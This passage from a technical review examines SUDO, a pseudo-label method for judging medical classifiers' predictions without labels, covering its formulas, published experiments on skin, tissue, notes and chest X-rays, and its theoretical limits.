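They set m to the number of photographs in the interval with the fewest, and draw that many from every interval without drawing any photograph twice. This keeps the values comparable, but they broke the rule for the unlabelled notes, where the sample was five times as large at low scores as at high ones. They also recommend sampling at least half of the cases in each interval, which conflicts with equal samples when the intervals differ greatly in size. If one interval holds 2,000 photographs and another holds 50, equal samples cover only 2.5% of the larger one.

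Larrea and colleagues avoid the conflict by sorting the target data by score, dividing it into 5, 10 or 20 groups of equal size, and using every case in each group. The drawback is that some groups then span a wide range of scores. A group that runs from 0.3 to 0.9 may mix cases that the model treats very differently.

Small samples can reverse the sign of SUDO. In the labelled notes, the interval from 0.20 to 0.25 had a SUDO of +0.05 with 50 cases and −0.05 with 200. Kiyasseh and colleagues therefore advise considering the sign only if the absolute value is large. Yet their example cut-off for reliable predictions in the unlabelled notes is also an absolute value of 0.05. A cut-off has to be well above the variation between samples, which a clinic can measure by repeating the procedure.

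### Repeats and light classifiers

Kiyasseh and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with different random samples, which means training 100 classifiers when there are ten intervals and two pseudo-labels. Larrea and colleagues repeated it 300 times, which means training 6,000 classifiers for each model they assessed with ten groups.

The results of these runs should be averaged before taking absolute values. If an interval's SUDO alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 across runs, its average is zero, as it should be for a mixed interval. Taking absolute values first would give 0.05 and make the interval look purer than it is.

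Training thousands of classifiers is practical because they only have to accept the data and be able to separate the classes, and don't have to resemble the deployed model. Kiyasseh and colleagues ran each image through a large network once, stored the resulting features and trained logistic regressions on them. More complex classifiers took longer to train and didn't change the findings. For the tissue images, the features came from the network whose predictions they were checking. Larrea and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on stored features, and didn't need a graphics processor for the training.

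The comparison can use accuracy or another metric instead of AUC, as long as the metric is the same for both classifiers. The labels of the held-out source images must be mostly correct with any metric, because label errors distort the measured performance of both classifiers.

### More than two classes

Kiyasseh and colleagues propose extending SUDO to any number of classes, although their experiments always used two pseudo-labels. The extension uses each class in turn as the pseudo-label, adds source images from the other classes, and trains one classifier per pseudo-label. SUDO is the largest difference in performance between any two of these classifiers.

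Suppose the classes are melanoma, mole and keratosis, and the three pseudo-labels give AUCs of 0.82, 0.60 and 0.58. The largest difference is 0.24, and the group is probably melanoma. But an even mixture of melanomas and moles might give 0.74, 0.73 and 0.55. The largest difference is still 0.19, because the group contains no keratoses, even though the first two labels are equally plausible. The difference between the best and second-best pseudo-label would be only 0.01 and would reveal the mixture. (These figures are invented too.)

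### The reliability-completeness curve

One use Kiyasseh and colleagues had in mind was filling gaps in cancer patients' records. Many records lack the doctor's rating of how well the patient can manage daily life, but a model can infer it from clinical notes. Researchers want the inferred ratings to be correct but also want few gaps to remain. The reliability-completeness curve describes this trade-off without using target labels.

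Let A be a set of intervals at the low end, whose cases the researchers accept as class 0, and B a set at the high end, whose cases they accept as class 1. The cases in between go to a person. Reliability is

R = ½ × (mean |SUDO| over A + mean |SUDO| over B)

and completeness is the share of all M target cases that they accept:

C = (number of cases in A or B) / M

One starts with the outermost interval at each end and adds further intervals towards the middle, recording R and C each time. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into six intervals, with these invented values from the lowest scores to the highest:

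| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SUDO | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.21 |

Accepting only intervals 1 and 6 gives R = ½ × (0.25 + 0.21) = 0.230 and C = 500/1,000 = 0.5. Adding intervals 2 and 5 lowers R to 0.185 and raises C to 0.8. Accepting everything gives R = 0.133 and C = 1.

The area under this curve is the AURCC. With K points on the curve, the trapezoid rule gives

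AURCC = Σ ½ × [R(k) + R(k+1)] × [C(k+1) − C(k)], summed from k = 1 to K − 1

For the six intervals, this is ½ × (0.230 + 0.185) × 0.3 + ½ × (0.185 + 0.133) × 0.2 = 0.094. Higher is better for AURCC, unlike for AURC.

Kiyasseh and colleagues print different equations, which cannot be right as written. Their formula for completeness doesn't divide by M, although they describe completeness as a fraction between 0 and 1. In the example, it would give 500 instead of 0.5. Their formula for the area divides by the change in completeness, whereas the trapezoid rule multiplies by it. Their formula also divides the sum by K.

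A flat curve makes the second error easy to check. If reliability is 0.2 at every level of completeness from 0 to 1, the area is 0.2. With ten equal steps, the printed formula gives 2. Multiplying by the change in completeness but still dividing by K gives 0.02, so the division by K must also be removed. The corrected formula matches Larrea and colleagues' description of AURCC as the trapezoidal area, with completeness as a fraction.

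It is unclear how Kiyasseh and colleagues calculated their published values, such as 0.86 for one skin-lesion model. The corrected area cannot exceed the highest reliability on the curve, and a reliability of 0.86 would require average AUC differences as large as that between 0.95 and 0.09. It seems more likely that they used a different scaling. They stress that the order of the models matters rather than the absolute values.

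The starting point of the curve also affects comparisons between models. In the example, the curve begins at a completeness of 0.5 because half the photographs lie in the two outermost intervals. Extending it to zero at the same reliability raises the AURCC from 0.094 to 0.209. Groups of equal size remove this problem because every model's curve then covers the same range, which is 0.2 to 1 with ten groups.

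AURCC does not depend on the sign of SUDO, so it does not distinguish a good model from one that is systematically wrong. Replacing every score s with 1 − s would reverse the predictions without changing the AURCC, if the intervals are symmetric and the stored features stay the same.

### The older method of reverse testing

Fan and Davidson (2006), in *Reverse Testing*, had already used pseudo-labels to choose between models on unlabelled data. Suppose the candidates are a decision tree and a logistic regression, both trained on source data. Each of them labels the whole target set. Researchers then train a new tree and a new regression on the first model's labels, and another pair on the second model's labels. They test all four new classifiers on the labelled source data. With invented accuracies, the result might be:

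| New classifier | Trained on the tree's labels | Trained on the regression's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Regression | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Both new classifiers do better with the regression's labels, so the researchers choose the original regression. If the two rows had favored different labels, the method would have given no answer.

Fan and Davidson tested this on five datasets. To create a covariate shift, they sorted the training records by one feature and removed the first quarter. In 30 comparisons between pairs of models, reverse testing picked the better model 25 times and the worse one twice, and was inconclusive three times. Ten-fold cross-validation, which estimates accuracy by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the training data, picked the better model only 17 times.

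Reverse testing uses each model's own predictions as pseudo-labels for the target examples and evaluates the labelling of the whole dataset, so it can rank models but not flag a group of doubtful predictions. SUDO tries every possible label on one interval at a time, so it can find the mixed groups. Another related method, reverse classification accuracy (RCA), trains on predicted organ outlines in medical images.

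Kiyasseh and colleagues also argue that SUDO has an advantage because it works directly on the target data, while reverse testing relies heavily on held-out data that represent the target data. This contrast seems overstated, because both methods train on target examples and test on labelled source examples. Unlike reverse testing, SUDO uses training sets in which one class comes entirely from the target data and the other entirely from the source data. If the two clinics use different cameras, the new classifier can learn to tell the cameras apart instead of the lesions.

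## How has the pseudo-label discrepancy score performed on medical data?

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on skin lesions, tissue images and cancer patients' notes, as well as product reviews and simulated data. In most of these tests, they computed SUDO for each score interval, then used the true labels to find the share of positive cases in each interval, such as the share of malignant lesions. If SUDO works, it should fall as that share rises, so the correlation between the two should be close to −1.

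| Target data | Shift from source data | Intervals | Correlation | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, DeepDerm model | yes | 10 | −0.84 | −0.96 to −0.45 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 model | yes | 10 | −0.76 | −0.94 to −0.25 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | yes | 11 | −0.79 | −0.94 to −0.36 |
| Cancer patients' notes with known ratings | no | not stated | 0.95 in size | – |

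The ranges in the last column are calculated with Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, and assume that the score intervals are independent observations. They are wide because each correlation is calculated from ten or eleven points, regardless of how many images those points summarize. SUDO evidently carries some information about the class mix, but these tests don't distinguish a moderate relationship from a nearly perfect one.

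The skin lesion images were the 656 photographs in the Diverse Dermatology Images collection from Stanford's clinics, which Daneshjou and colleagues published in 2022. The two classifiers, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model, had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.92 on their own data, but only 0.56 and 0.67 on these photographs. For DeepDerm, the paper's text gives the correlation as −0.84, while a figure caption gives its magnitude as 0.94. The text of *SUDO* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, also gives −0.84, so that is probably the right number.

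The tissue images came from Camelyon17. The classifier was trained on 302,436 images from other hospitals and misclassified about 15% of the target images, or roughly 13,000. The paper does not report how many of these errors had scores outside the 0.10 to 0.75 range that SUDO covered. Those would be the most confident errors, which a hospital cannot find by sorting predictions by confidence, so the test leaves out the cases where SUDO could help most.

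### Would the model's own score do as well?

A model's score is supposed to follow the share of positive cases. If the model is well calibrated, about 5% of cases with scores between 0 and 0.1 are positive, about 15% of those between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Subtracting each interval's midpoint from 0.5 then gives a number whose correlation with the share of positive cases is almost −1, and this doesn't require training a classifier.

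The model was fairly accurate on the tissue images, so SUDO could reach −0.79 there without adding any information to the model's own score. The features for this test also came from the network being tested, so an image that the network scores highly probably resembles the source tumours in those features, whether or not it contains a tumour.

The DeepDerm result is harder to explain this way, because an AUC of 0.56 means the score was barely informative. The share of malignant lesions might still have risen steadily across the ten intervals. The AUC depends mostly on the intervals with the most photographs, while the correlation weights every interval equally.

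The paper's main text does not directly compare SUDO with confidence. A simple way to compare them would be to correlate the interval midpoints with the share of positives and then check whether SUDO explains any of the remaining variation.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a SUDO of zero corresponds to an even mixture of classes. If a new camera raised every interval's SUDO by 0.2, the correlation would stay the same, but an even mixture of benign and malignant lesions would look mostly benign. This may be a problem in the labelled notes, where SUDO was close to zero for scores between 0.20 and 0.25. A calibrated model would have about 22% positive cases in that range, rather than 50%, so either the model's scores were too low or a SUDO of zero did not correspond to an even mixture.

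In the same notes, the magnitude of the correlation stayed above 0.94 when Kiyasseh and colleagues cut the sample from 200 to 50 cases per interval, and when they replaced logistic regression with a random forest (an average of many decision trees). So the order of the intervals is fairly stable, at least without a distribution shift.

### An overconfident model

Kiyasseh and colleagues argue that SUDO is most valuable when a model is overconfident. To test this, they trained a small network to recognize positive Amazon reviews under distribution shift, and kept training it for too long so that its scores moved towards 0 and 1. The data included 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews each for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. They report that SUDO still correlated well with the model's performance, but they don't give a number for the correlation in the main text.

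Most of an overconfident model's predictions fall into the two outermost intervals. SUDO assigns a single value to each interval, so it can't separate the correct predictions from the errors within one. The correlation gives each of the eight middle intervals as much weight as each outer one, even though the middle intervals held so few reviews that the researchers could sample only ten from each.

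SUDO's robustness here may also have a simpler explanation. If the extra training mostly stretched the scores without changing their order, each interval would still contain similar kinds of reviews. Such stretching would not change a ranking by confidence either.

### Simulated shifts and wrong labels

The simulations used points on a plane, with two classes centred at (1, 1) and (2, 2) in the source data. In the target data, the centres were at (2, −1) and (3, 0), so both classes had moved by the same amount in the same direction. In this setting, the size of the correlation stayed above 0.87 even when one class had eight times as many points as the other, or when there was a third class that the model had never seen.

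These tests are fairly easy. Both classes moved together, so a classifier trained on target points still separates the source points in the right direction. The third class was centred at (3, −1), equally far from the other two, so its points would tend to get scores between theirs. When Kiyasseh and colleagues drastically changed the two classes' relative positions, SUDO became much less useful.

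They also tested the effect of wrong labels in the held-out source data, which SUDO uses to evaluate its classifiers. When they flipped a random 50% of these labels, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33. This drop is unsurprising because flipping a random half of the labels in a two-class dataset removes all the information from them. Every classifier then has an expected AUC of 0.5, every interval has an expected SUDO of zero, and a correlation of 0.33 across ten intervals is well within the range of chance.

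Smaller error rates are more relevant to a hospital. With equal numbers of both classes and a share η of labels flipped at random, the expected result is

SUDO with wrong labels = (1 − 2η) × SUDO with correct labels

A true value of 0.25 becomes 0.20 with 10% wrong labels and 0.10 with 30%. All intervals shrink by the same factor, so the correlation may not change much. A fixed cut-off is more vulnerable, because groups that should pass may fall below it. Systematic errors, such as doctors missing one type of melanoma, can distort the results in other ways.

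### Do SUDO's groups live as long as expected?

The largest test used Flatiron Health's records from about 280 US cancer clinics. Kiyasseh and colleagues disclose in their preprint that three of the four authors worked for the company and held stock in its parent, Roche.

The model had to predict a patient's ECOG performance status, a doctor's rating of how well the patient manages daily life, from 0 (no limitations) to 5 (death). The researchers counted ratings of 0 and 1 as low and 2 to 4 as high, because cancer trials usually admit only patients with a rating below 2. The model's inputs were counts of 1,000 common word pairs in the notes from the 30 days before a treatment began. Phrases such as "normal activity" were typical of low ratings, and "cannot carry" of high ones. The model's AUC was 0.93 on notes with known ratings.

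Another 33,618 sets of notes had no rating. A doctor may have left it out because the patient was obviously well, so these notes probably differ from the rated ones, and the distribution of the model's scores did differ. With no ratings to check against, Kiyasseh and colleagues turned to survival, since patients with high ratings usually die sooner. They used SUDO to choose score ranges for three groups and considered only patients starting their first treatment:

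| Group | Score | Patients | Median survival | Median survival with a known rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating | up to 0.2 | 12,603 | 1.87 years | 2.07 years |
| Uncertain | 0.2 to 0.5 | 3,729 | – | – |
| High rating | 0.5 or more | 552 | 0.68 years | 0.95 years |

The researchers could thus fill in ratings for 78% of these patients, and the two groups differed in survival roughly as expected. Across score intervals, the correlation between SUDO and median survival was 0.97 in size. (The Results section counts ten intervals for this analysis, while the Methods section counts 14.)

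This is good evidence that the model's scores are related to patients' health, but much weaker evidence for SUDO, because the groups are ranges of the score. Cutting the scores at 0.2 and 0.5 for any other reason would have given the same survival times. The correlation has the same problem as the earlier ones, since survival presumably falls as the score rises.

Survival is also an imperfect substitute for the rating. The database covers 20 groups of patients with different cancers, from early breast cancer to metastatic pancreatic cancer, and the researchers adjusted only for the line of treatment. A model that had learned to recognize the deadlier cancers would therefore also pass this test. Patients with inferred low ratings survived for somewhat less time than those with known low ratings. This could be because the inferred group included some frail patients whom the model had missed,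 or because it had a different mix of cancers.

A more direct test would be to have doctors rate a few hundred of these patients from their full records. Researchers could then compare error rates in the accepted and uncertain groups, and compare SUDO's cut-offs with cut-offs based on confidence alone.

### Comparing skin tones and choosing between two models

Kiyasseh and colleagues also propose using SUDO to check whether a model works worse for some patients. They took photographs that the HAM10000 model scored below 0.20, meaning it considered the lesion benign, and sampled 200 from patients with the lightest skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and 200 from those with the darkest (types V and VI). SUDO was higher for light skin (0.60) than for dark skin (0.58), and so was the percentage of "benign" predictions that were correct according to the true labels (83% versus 78%).

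That agreement is weak evidence, because with only two groups SUDO had an even chance of ordering them correctly by luck. If the percentages also come from about 200 photographs each, the standard error of their difference is about 4 percentage points, so the 5-point difference could itself be due to chance. The published SUDO values, 0.60 and 0.58, also seem too large to be differences between two AUCs. They may be ordinary AUCs, since the Methods section mentions only the AUC of the new classifiers.

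The first test of AURCC has similar limits because it compared only two models. AURCC was 0.86 for the HAM10000 model and 0.62 for DeepDerm, which matches the order of their true AUCs, 0.67 and 0.56. A random ranking of two models would match half the time.

The comparison may also have been uneven, because the SUDO values came from 50 photographs per interval for the HAM10000 model and only 10 for DeepDerm. Under the rough formula for AUC given earlier, an interval that contains only benign lesions has a SUDO of 0.34 with 50 photographs and 0.22 with 10. If the curves used these samples, the HAM10000 model would have had an advantage of about 50% regardless of the quality of its predictions. Random noise would partly offset this advantage, because it inflates the absolute values for mixed intervals and is greater with 10 photographs.

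### Ranking six chest X-ray models

Few researchers outside the original team seem to have tested SUDO. The most useful independent study is by Larrea and colleagues, who in August 2026 tested whether AURCC can rank models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They compared five models pretrained on medical images with CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text. The target data came from the PadChest collection, which none of the models had been trained on, and the labelled source data came from MIMIC-CXR, NIH ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert.

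The researchers used each model in two ways. The zero-shot version needs no training and compares an X-ray with ten written descriptions of pneumonia and ten of its absence. The trained version trains a small network on the model's features, using source data. As a baseline, they ranked the models by their AUC on held-out source images.

They measured agreement with the true ranking, by AUC on PadChest, using Spearman's correlation. For six models it is

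ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 35

A perfect ranking scores 1. If two neighbouring models swap places, each is off by one rank, the sum is 2, and ρ is 0.943. Moving one model by two places, so that two others each shift by one, gives a sum of 6 and a ρ of 0.829. With ten groups per model, the results were:

| Source data | Zero-shot, AURCC | Zero-shot, source AUC | Trained, AURCC | Trained, source AUC |
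|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.714 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.943 | 0.943 |

AURCC did well in absolute terms. Only six of the 720 possible orders of six models score 0.943 or better, so the trained versions' score of 0.943 is unlikely to be luck. In all three trained comparisons, AURCC correctly ranked general-purpose CLIP last, and the models it swapped had similar true AUCs. The trained versions scored the same with 5 or 20 groups.

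But AURCC did not clearly beat the baseline. It gave the better ranking in two of the six comparisons, gave the worse one in three, and tied in one. All six comparisons use the same six models and the same target data, so this tally is less informative than six independent tests would be.

AURCC's success may also partly reflect the quality of each model's features rather than its target predictions. Larrea and colleagues trained the new classifiers on those features and tested them on source images, so a model with better features will tend to produce larger differences between the two AUCs and therefore a higher AURCC. However, the source collections had appeared in the medical models' pretraining data, which could have distorted the baseline.

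### When few source labels are available

Larrea and colleagues' main argument for AURCC concerns hospitals with few labelled images. They repeatedly drew smaller held-out sets and recomputed both rankings for the trained versions. The values for the smaller sets are averages over 20 draws, as are both values for all 113 CheXpert images:

| Source data | Held-out images | AURCC | Source AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
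| MIMIC-CXR | 7,506 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 50 | 0.683 | 0.605 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 954 | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 100 | 0.911 | 0.749 |
| CheXpert | 113 | 0.980 | 0.943 |
| CheXpert | 100 | 0.977 | 0.897 |
| CheXpert | 50 | 0.880 | 0.706 |

With 50 held-out images, AURCC gave a better ranking than AUC for all three sources. An AUC computed on so few images is very noisy, while AURCC averages many comparisons and also uses the target images. With MIMIC-CXR as the source, however, neither ranking was good at that size, and AURCC was not better with larger held-out sets.

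The experiment shrank only the held-out set, so it does not quite represent a hospital with few labels. For MIMIC-CXR, the training set still had about 30,000 labelled images. A hospital with that many could move some into the held-out set or use cross-validation instead of judging its models on 50 images, and the baseline would improve. CheXpert, with about 450 training images, comes closer to a real shortage. The advantage there was clear at 50 held-out images and small at 113.

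### The effect of matching the share of positive cases

Before computing AURCC, Larrea and colleagues removed target images until the share with pneumonia matched that of the source data, but they used all the PadChest images for the true AUCs. Matching the proportions requires target labels, which a hospital would not have. They describe the step as an experimental control and say the method doesn't require it, but their results do not show how well AURCC works when the class proportions differ.

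A calculation with the same rough formula suggests that this could matter a great deal. Suppose one model ranks every positive case above every negative one, while another ranks cases at random, and both use the same stored features. With ten groups of equal size, their AURCC values would be:

| Positive cases in target data | Images per group | Perfect model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
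| 3% | 50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 3% | 5,000 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

When 30% of cases are positive, the perfect model fills three groups with positives and seven with negatives, so every group is pure. When only 3% are positive, they all fall in its top group and make up 30% of it. That group looks mixed, which lowers the model's AURCC. The random model spreads the positives evenly, so each of its ten groups is 97% negative and looks reliable. With 50 images per group, the random model therefore gets a higher AURCC than the perfect one. With larger samples in this example, the perfect model scores higher, but the gap is still modest.

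Real features and real shifts will change these numbers, but many diseases are rare where hospitals would use such models. A hospital that wants to rank models by AURCC should first try it on source data, where it can check the result, subsampled to a realistic share of positive cases.

Larrea and colleagues studied only one disease and one target collection. They tested whether AURCC ranks whole models, so their study does not show whether SUDO flags the right groups of predictions. *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, a 2026 scoping review, nevertheless suggests using SUDO to find unreliable predictions and bias in high-stakes tools when true labels are missing.

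## When do confidence and the discrepancy score flag different predictions?

With two classes, confidence depends only on how far a score lies from 0.5, and SUDO depends only on the interval that contains the score. Two photographs that score 0.31 therefore get the same confidence and the same SUDO value, even if one shows a melanoma and the other a harmless mole.

Predictions in the same interval can differ in confidence, but they share one SUDO value. For example, if the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.5, a photograph that scores 0.26 has higher confidence than one that scores 0.49. Kiyasseh and colleagues acknowledge that SUDO cannot rate individual predictions in practice, because its classifiers need a reasonable number of examples to learn from.

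The groups can be defined by other attributes as well as the score. Kiyasseh and colleagues computed SUDO separately for light and dark skin within one score interval, so two photographs with the same score could get different values. Confidence can't distinguish such photographs, but computing SUDO this way requires enough photographs of each skin tone.

### Two cut-offs

A confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts scores up to 0.2 as benign and scores from 0.8 as malignant. The two cut-offs are always symmetric around 0.5. The rule that Kiyasseh and colleagues give for accepting predictions also has two cut-offs, but they can lie anywhere. Under this rule, SUDO can differ from confidence only by moving the cut-offs. (A clinic could instead reject every interval with a small absolute SUDO, wherever it lies, but it would still be choosing ranges of the score.)

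Two cut-offs are enough as long as the chance of malignancy rises with the score. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes Chow's rule, which gives the best decision when an error has a loss of 1 and passing a case to a person has a loss of c, with c below 0.5. The rule answers "malignant" if the true probability of malignancy is above 1 − c, answers "benign" if it is below c, and passes everything in between to a person. With c = 0.2, it answers "malignant" whether a lesion's probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

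SUDO would therefore be useful if it showed where the true probability crosses 0.2 and 0.8. But SUDO isn't a probability, and the SUDO value that corresponds to 20% malignant lesions changes with the sample size and the features.

Moving the cut-offs sometimes changes very little. In the cancer patients' notes, Kiyasseh and colleagues accepted predictions with scores up to 0.2 or from 0.5 upward. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have accepted the same 12,603 patients at the low end, so the two rules could differ only for patients who scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Those patients all belong to the high-rating group of 552, so they make up at most about 3% of the 16,884 patients.

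### A worked comparison

The cut-offs matter more when many cases lie in a range where the model's scores are misleading. Suppose a clinic has 1,600 photographs, 400 in each of four score intervals, and the model predicts "malignant" for scores of 0.5 or higher. The clinic wants the model to answer 1,200 cases (75%).

| Score | Prediction | Truly malignant | Errors | Errors accepted using confidence | Errors accepted using purity |
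|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | benign | 4% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | benign | 50% | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | malignant | 92% | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.75 to 1 | malignant | 98% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | | 256 | 140 | 56 |

Ranking by confidence accepts the two outer intervals first. If the scores are evenly spread, it then accepts the half of each middle interval that is further from 0.5. This adds 200 cases from the second interval, of which 100 are errors (assuming the share of malignant lesions is the same throughout the interval), and 200 from the third, of which 16 are errors. The selective risk is 140/1,200, or 11.7%.

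An ideal purity score would rank the intervals by the true share of their larger class. It would reject the whole second interval and accept the other three, giving a selective risk of 56/1,200, or 4.7%. The risk falls only because the rejected range moves from the middle of the scale to where the classes are mixed.

SUDO could come close to this ideal. With 50 photographs per interval and no distribution shift, the rough formula used earlier gives SUDO values of +0.31, 0, −0.29 and −0.33, so the second interval looks the least pure. If a new camera added 0.15 to every value, they would become +0.46, +0.15, −0.14 and −0.18, and the third interval would have the smallest absolute value. A clinic that rejected the third interval would accept 224 errors in 1,200 cases (18.7%), a higher error rate than if it had used confidence.

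Temperature scaling would not help here, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and remains the least confident. Platt scaling fits an offset as well as a slope, so it could move the point of least confidence into the second interval, but fitting the offset requires labels from the target data.

A small number of labels would be enough to identify the interval with the most errors. If a dermatologist labelled 20 random photographs from each interval, 80 in all, there would be a more than 99% chance that the second interval had the most errors in the sample. The clinic would also learn that about half the predictions in that interval are wrong, which SUDO cannot show directly.

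Kiyasseh and colleagues concede that SUDO may be excessive when experts can label all the data with reasonable effort, and they see its main value in large datasets, where labelling everything is impractical. But cut-offs can be chosen from a random sample of labelled data, even in a large dataset. The precision of an estimate from a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's size, so 80 labels would work about as well for 1.6 million photographs as for 1,600. The case for SUDO is stronger when even a few labels are hard to get, such as when a diagnosis requires a biopsy or years of follow-up.

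### Pure groups with the wrong label

Predictions in an interval with high purity can still be wrong. Suppose 95% of the lesions in the second interval are malignant instead of 50%, and everything else in the table stays the same. The model still classifies all 400 as benign, so 380 of those predictions are wrong.

The third interval, with 92% malignant lesions, is now the least pure of the four. A clinic that accepts the three purest intervals therefore accepts the second one, with these results:

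| Rule | Cases accepted | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1,200 | 230 | 19.2% |
| Purity, ignoring the sign | 1,200 | 404 | 33.7% |
| Purity, rejecting intervals with the wrong sign | 1,200 | 56 | 4.7% |
| Purity, reversing predictions with the wrong sign | 1,600 | 76 | 4.8% |

The worst rule for accepting predictions becomes the best when it also checks whether the sign of SUDO agrees with the prediction. The rule published by Kiyasseh and colleagues does not include this check.

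Something like this may have happened in the notes without ratings. SUDO suggested that patients with scores below 0.2 were more likely to have a low rating and those above 0.3 a high one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would have disagreed with SUDO by predicting a low rating for everyone between 0.3 and 0.5. Kiyasseh and colleagues put these patients in the uncertain group, which was sensible because the sign of the discrepancy can change with the sample. Nobody knows whether SUDO or the model was right.

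### Errors that both scores miss

Suppose that 60% of the lesions in the first table's lowest interval are malignant instead of 4%, and that these 240 malignant lesions look just like benign lesions from the source clinic in the stored features that SUDO's classifiers use.

The model gives these lesions low scores, so it has high confidence that they are benign. In the stored features, the interval is indistinguishable from one containing only benign lesions, so SUDO is strongly positive, which seems to confirm the prediction. Checking the sign of SUDO therefore doesn't help.

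At 75% coverage, the confidence rule accepts 364 errors (30.3%), while the purity rule, with purity estimated by SUDO, accepts 280 (23.3%). Both sets of accepted cases include all 240 hidden cancers.

SUDO measures whether a group resembles one source class more than the other. This is evidence about the true labels only if the target lesions of each class still resemble the source lesions of that class. Storing features from a different network from the one being tested might help, since the other network may preserve a detail that the tested network discarded.

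### What SUDO would be with unlimited data

In the worked comparison, SUDO was useful because it gave a larger absolute value to an interval with 92% malignant lesions than to one with 50%. This difference arises partly because the samples are small. If an interval is a random mixture of the two source classes, both of SUDO's classifiers reach the same AUC with unlimited data, unless all the lesions in the interval belong to one class.

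To see why, let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the densities of the features x among malignant and benign source lesions. Their ratio, L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x), measures how much more typical x is of malignant lesions than of benign ones. Ranking lesions by L gives the highest possible AUC, A. If a share π of the lesions in an interval are malignant, the features in that interval have density πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀.

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible classifier ranks lesions by the ratio of the densities of its two training groups. When SUDO labels the interval "benign" and adds malignant source lesions, this ratio is

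p₁ / (πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀) = L / (πL + 1 − π)

When SUDO labels the interval "malignant" and adds benign source lesions, the ratio is

(πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀) / p₀ = πL + 1 − π

When π is strictly between 0 and 1, both expressions increase with L, so both classifiers rank the held-out source images in the best possible order. Both therefore have an AUC of A, and SUDO is zero.

If the interval contains only benign lesions, π is 0 and the second ratio is 1 for every lesion. That classifier therefore cannot distinguish between lesions, so its AUC is 0.5 and SUDO is A − 0.5. With A = 0.92, SUDO would be +0.42 for an interval with no malignant lesions, 0 for one with 1%, 50% or 99% malignant lesions, and −0.42 for one with only malignant lesions.

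This rarely happens with small samples. For example, in an interval where 4% of lesions are malignant, the first classifier's ratios for two lesions with L = 9 and L = 0.5 are 6.8 and 0.51, while the second classifier's are 1.32 and 0.98. Both classifiers rank the lesions in the same order, but the second needs far more data to learn that order because its ratios are much closer together.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, studied the same kind of contamination in general. Let α be the share of negatives in the group labelled positive, and β the share of positives in the group labelled negative. They prove that, for any way of ranking the cases,

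AUC on the contaminated groups = (1 − α − β) × AUC on clean data + (α + β)/2

A ranking that is best on the contaminated groups is therefore also best on clean data, provided that α + β is below 1. SUDO fits this framework. The pseudo-label "benign" gives α = 0 and β = π, and "malignant" gives α = 1 − π and β = 0. In agreement with the derivation above, learning is impossible when α + β = 1, which happens for "benign" if the interval is all malignant and for "malignant" if it is all benign.

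Menon and colleagues' upper bound on the shortfall in AUC, like the earlier bound, is inversely proportional to the gap between the two groups' malignant shares, 1 − α − β. It is also proportional to the square root of the excess loss on the contaminated groups. For the interval with 4% malignant lesions, the gap is 0.96 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second, so the second would need an excess loss 576 times smaller to get the same guarantee.

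Their experiments suggest the limit can be close with ordinary datasets. They trained small neural networks after flipping 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones. The AUC fell only from 0.975 to 0.951 on a collection of spam and ordinary emails, and from 0.991 to 0.988 on handwritten digits. If heavily contaminated labels still give a nearly perfect classifier, we can learn little about the contamination by comparing AUCs.

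Physicists use the same effect deliberately. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, wanted to distinguish particle jets started by quarks from those started by gluons without relying on simulated labels. They trained a network to separate one sample with 80% quark jets from another with 20%. With 150,000 simulated training examples, it did about as well as a network trained on pure samples. In a simpler test with 100 to 10,000 examples per sample, purity mattered much more when examples were few. The physicists want a classifier whose performance does not depend on the mixture, but SUDO works only if it does.

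All this applies to two classes. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini and Petersen, 2026) extends the physicists' method to more classes, but recovering the classes then takes an extra step during or after training, so the result for SUDO does not carry over directly to SUDO's multiclass version.

The formula of Menon and colleagues also suggests a possible change to SUDO. Instead of testing both classifiers on clean source images, one could test each on held-out examples from its own two groups. In the ideal case, the difference between the AUCs would then be

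(1 − 2π) × (A − 0.5)

With A = 0.9 and 20% malignant lesions, the AUCs would be 0.82 and 0.58, a difference of 0.24. The difference falls steadily from purely benign to purely malignant intervals and doesn't vanish with more data. However, it could disappear under distribution shift. If the target photographs came from a different camera, for example, both classifiers could recognize the camera, and both AUCs would approach 1. Testing on source images avoids rewarding a classifier for recognizing the camera.

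### Why real intervals can still give graded scores

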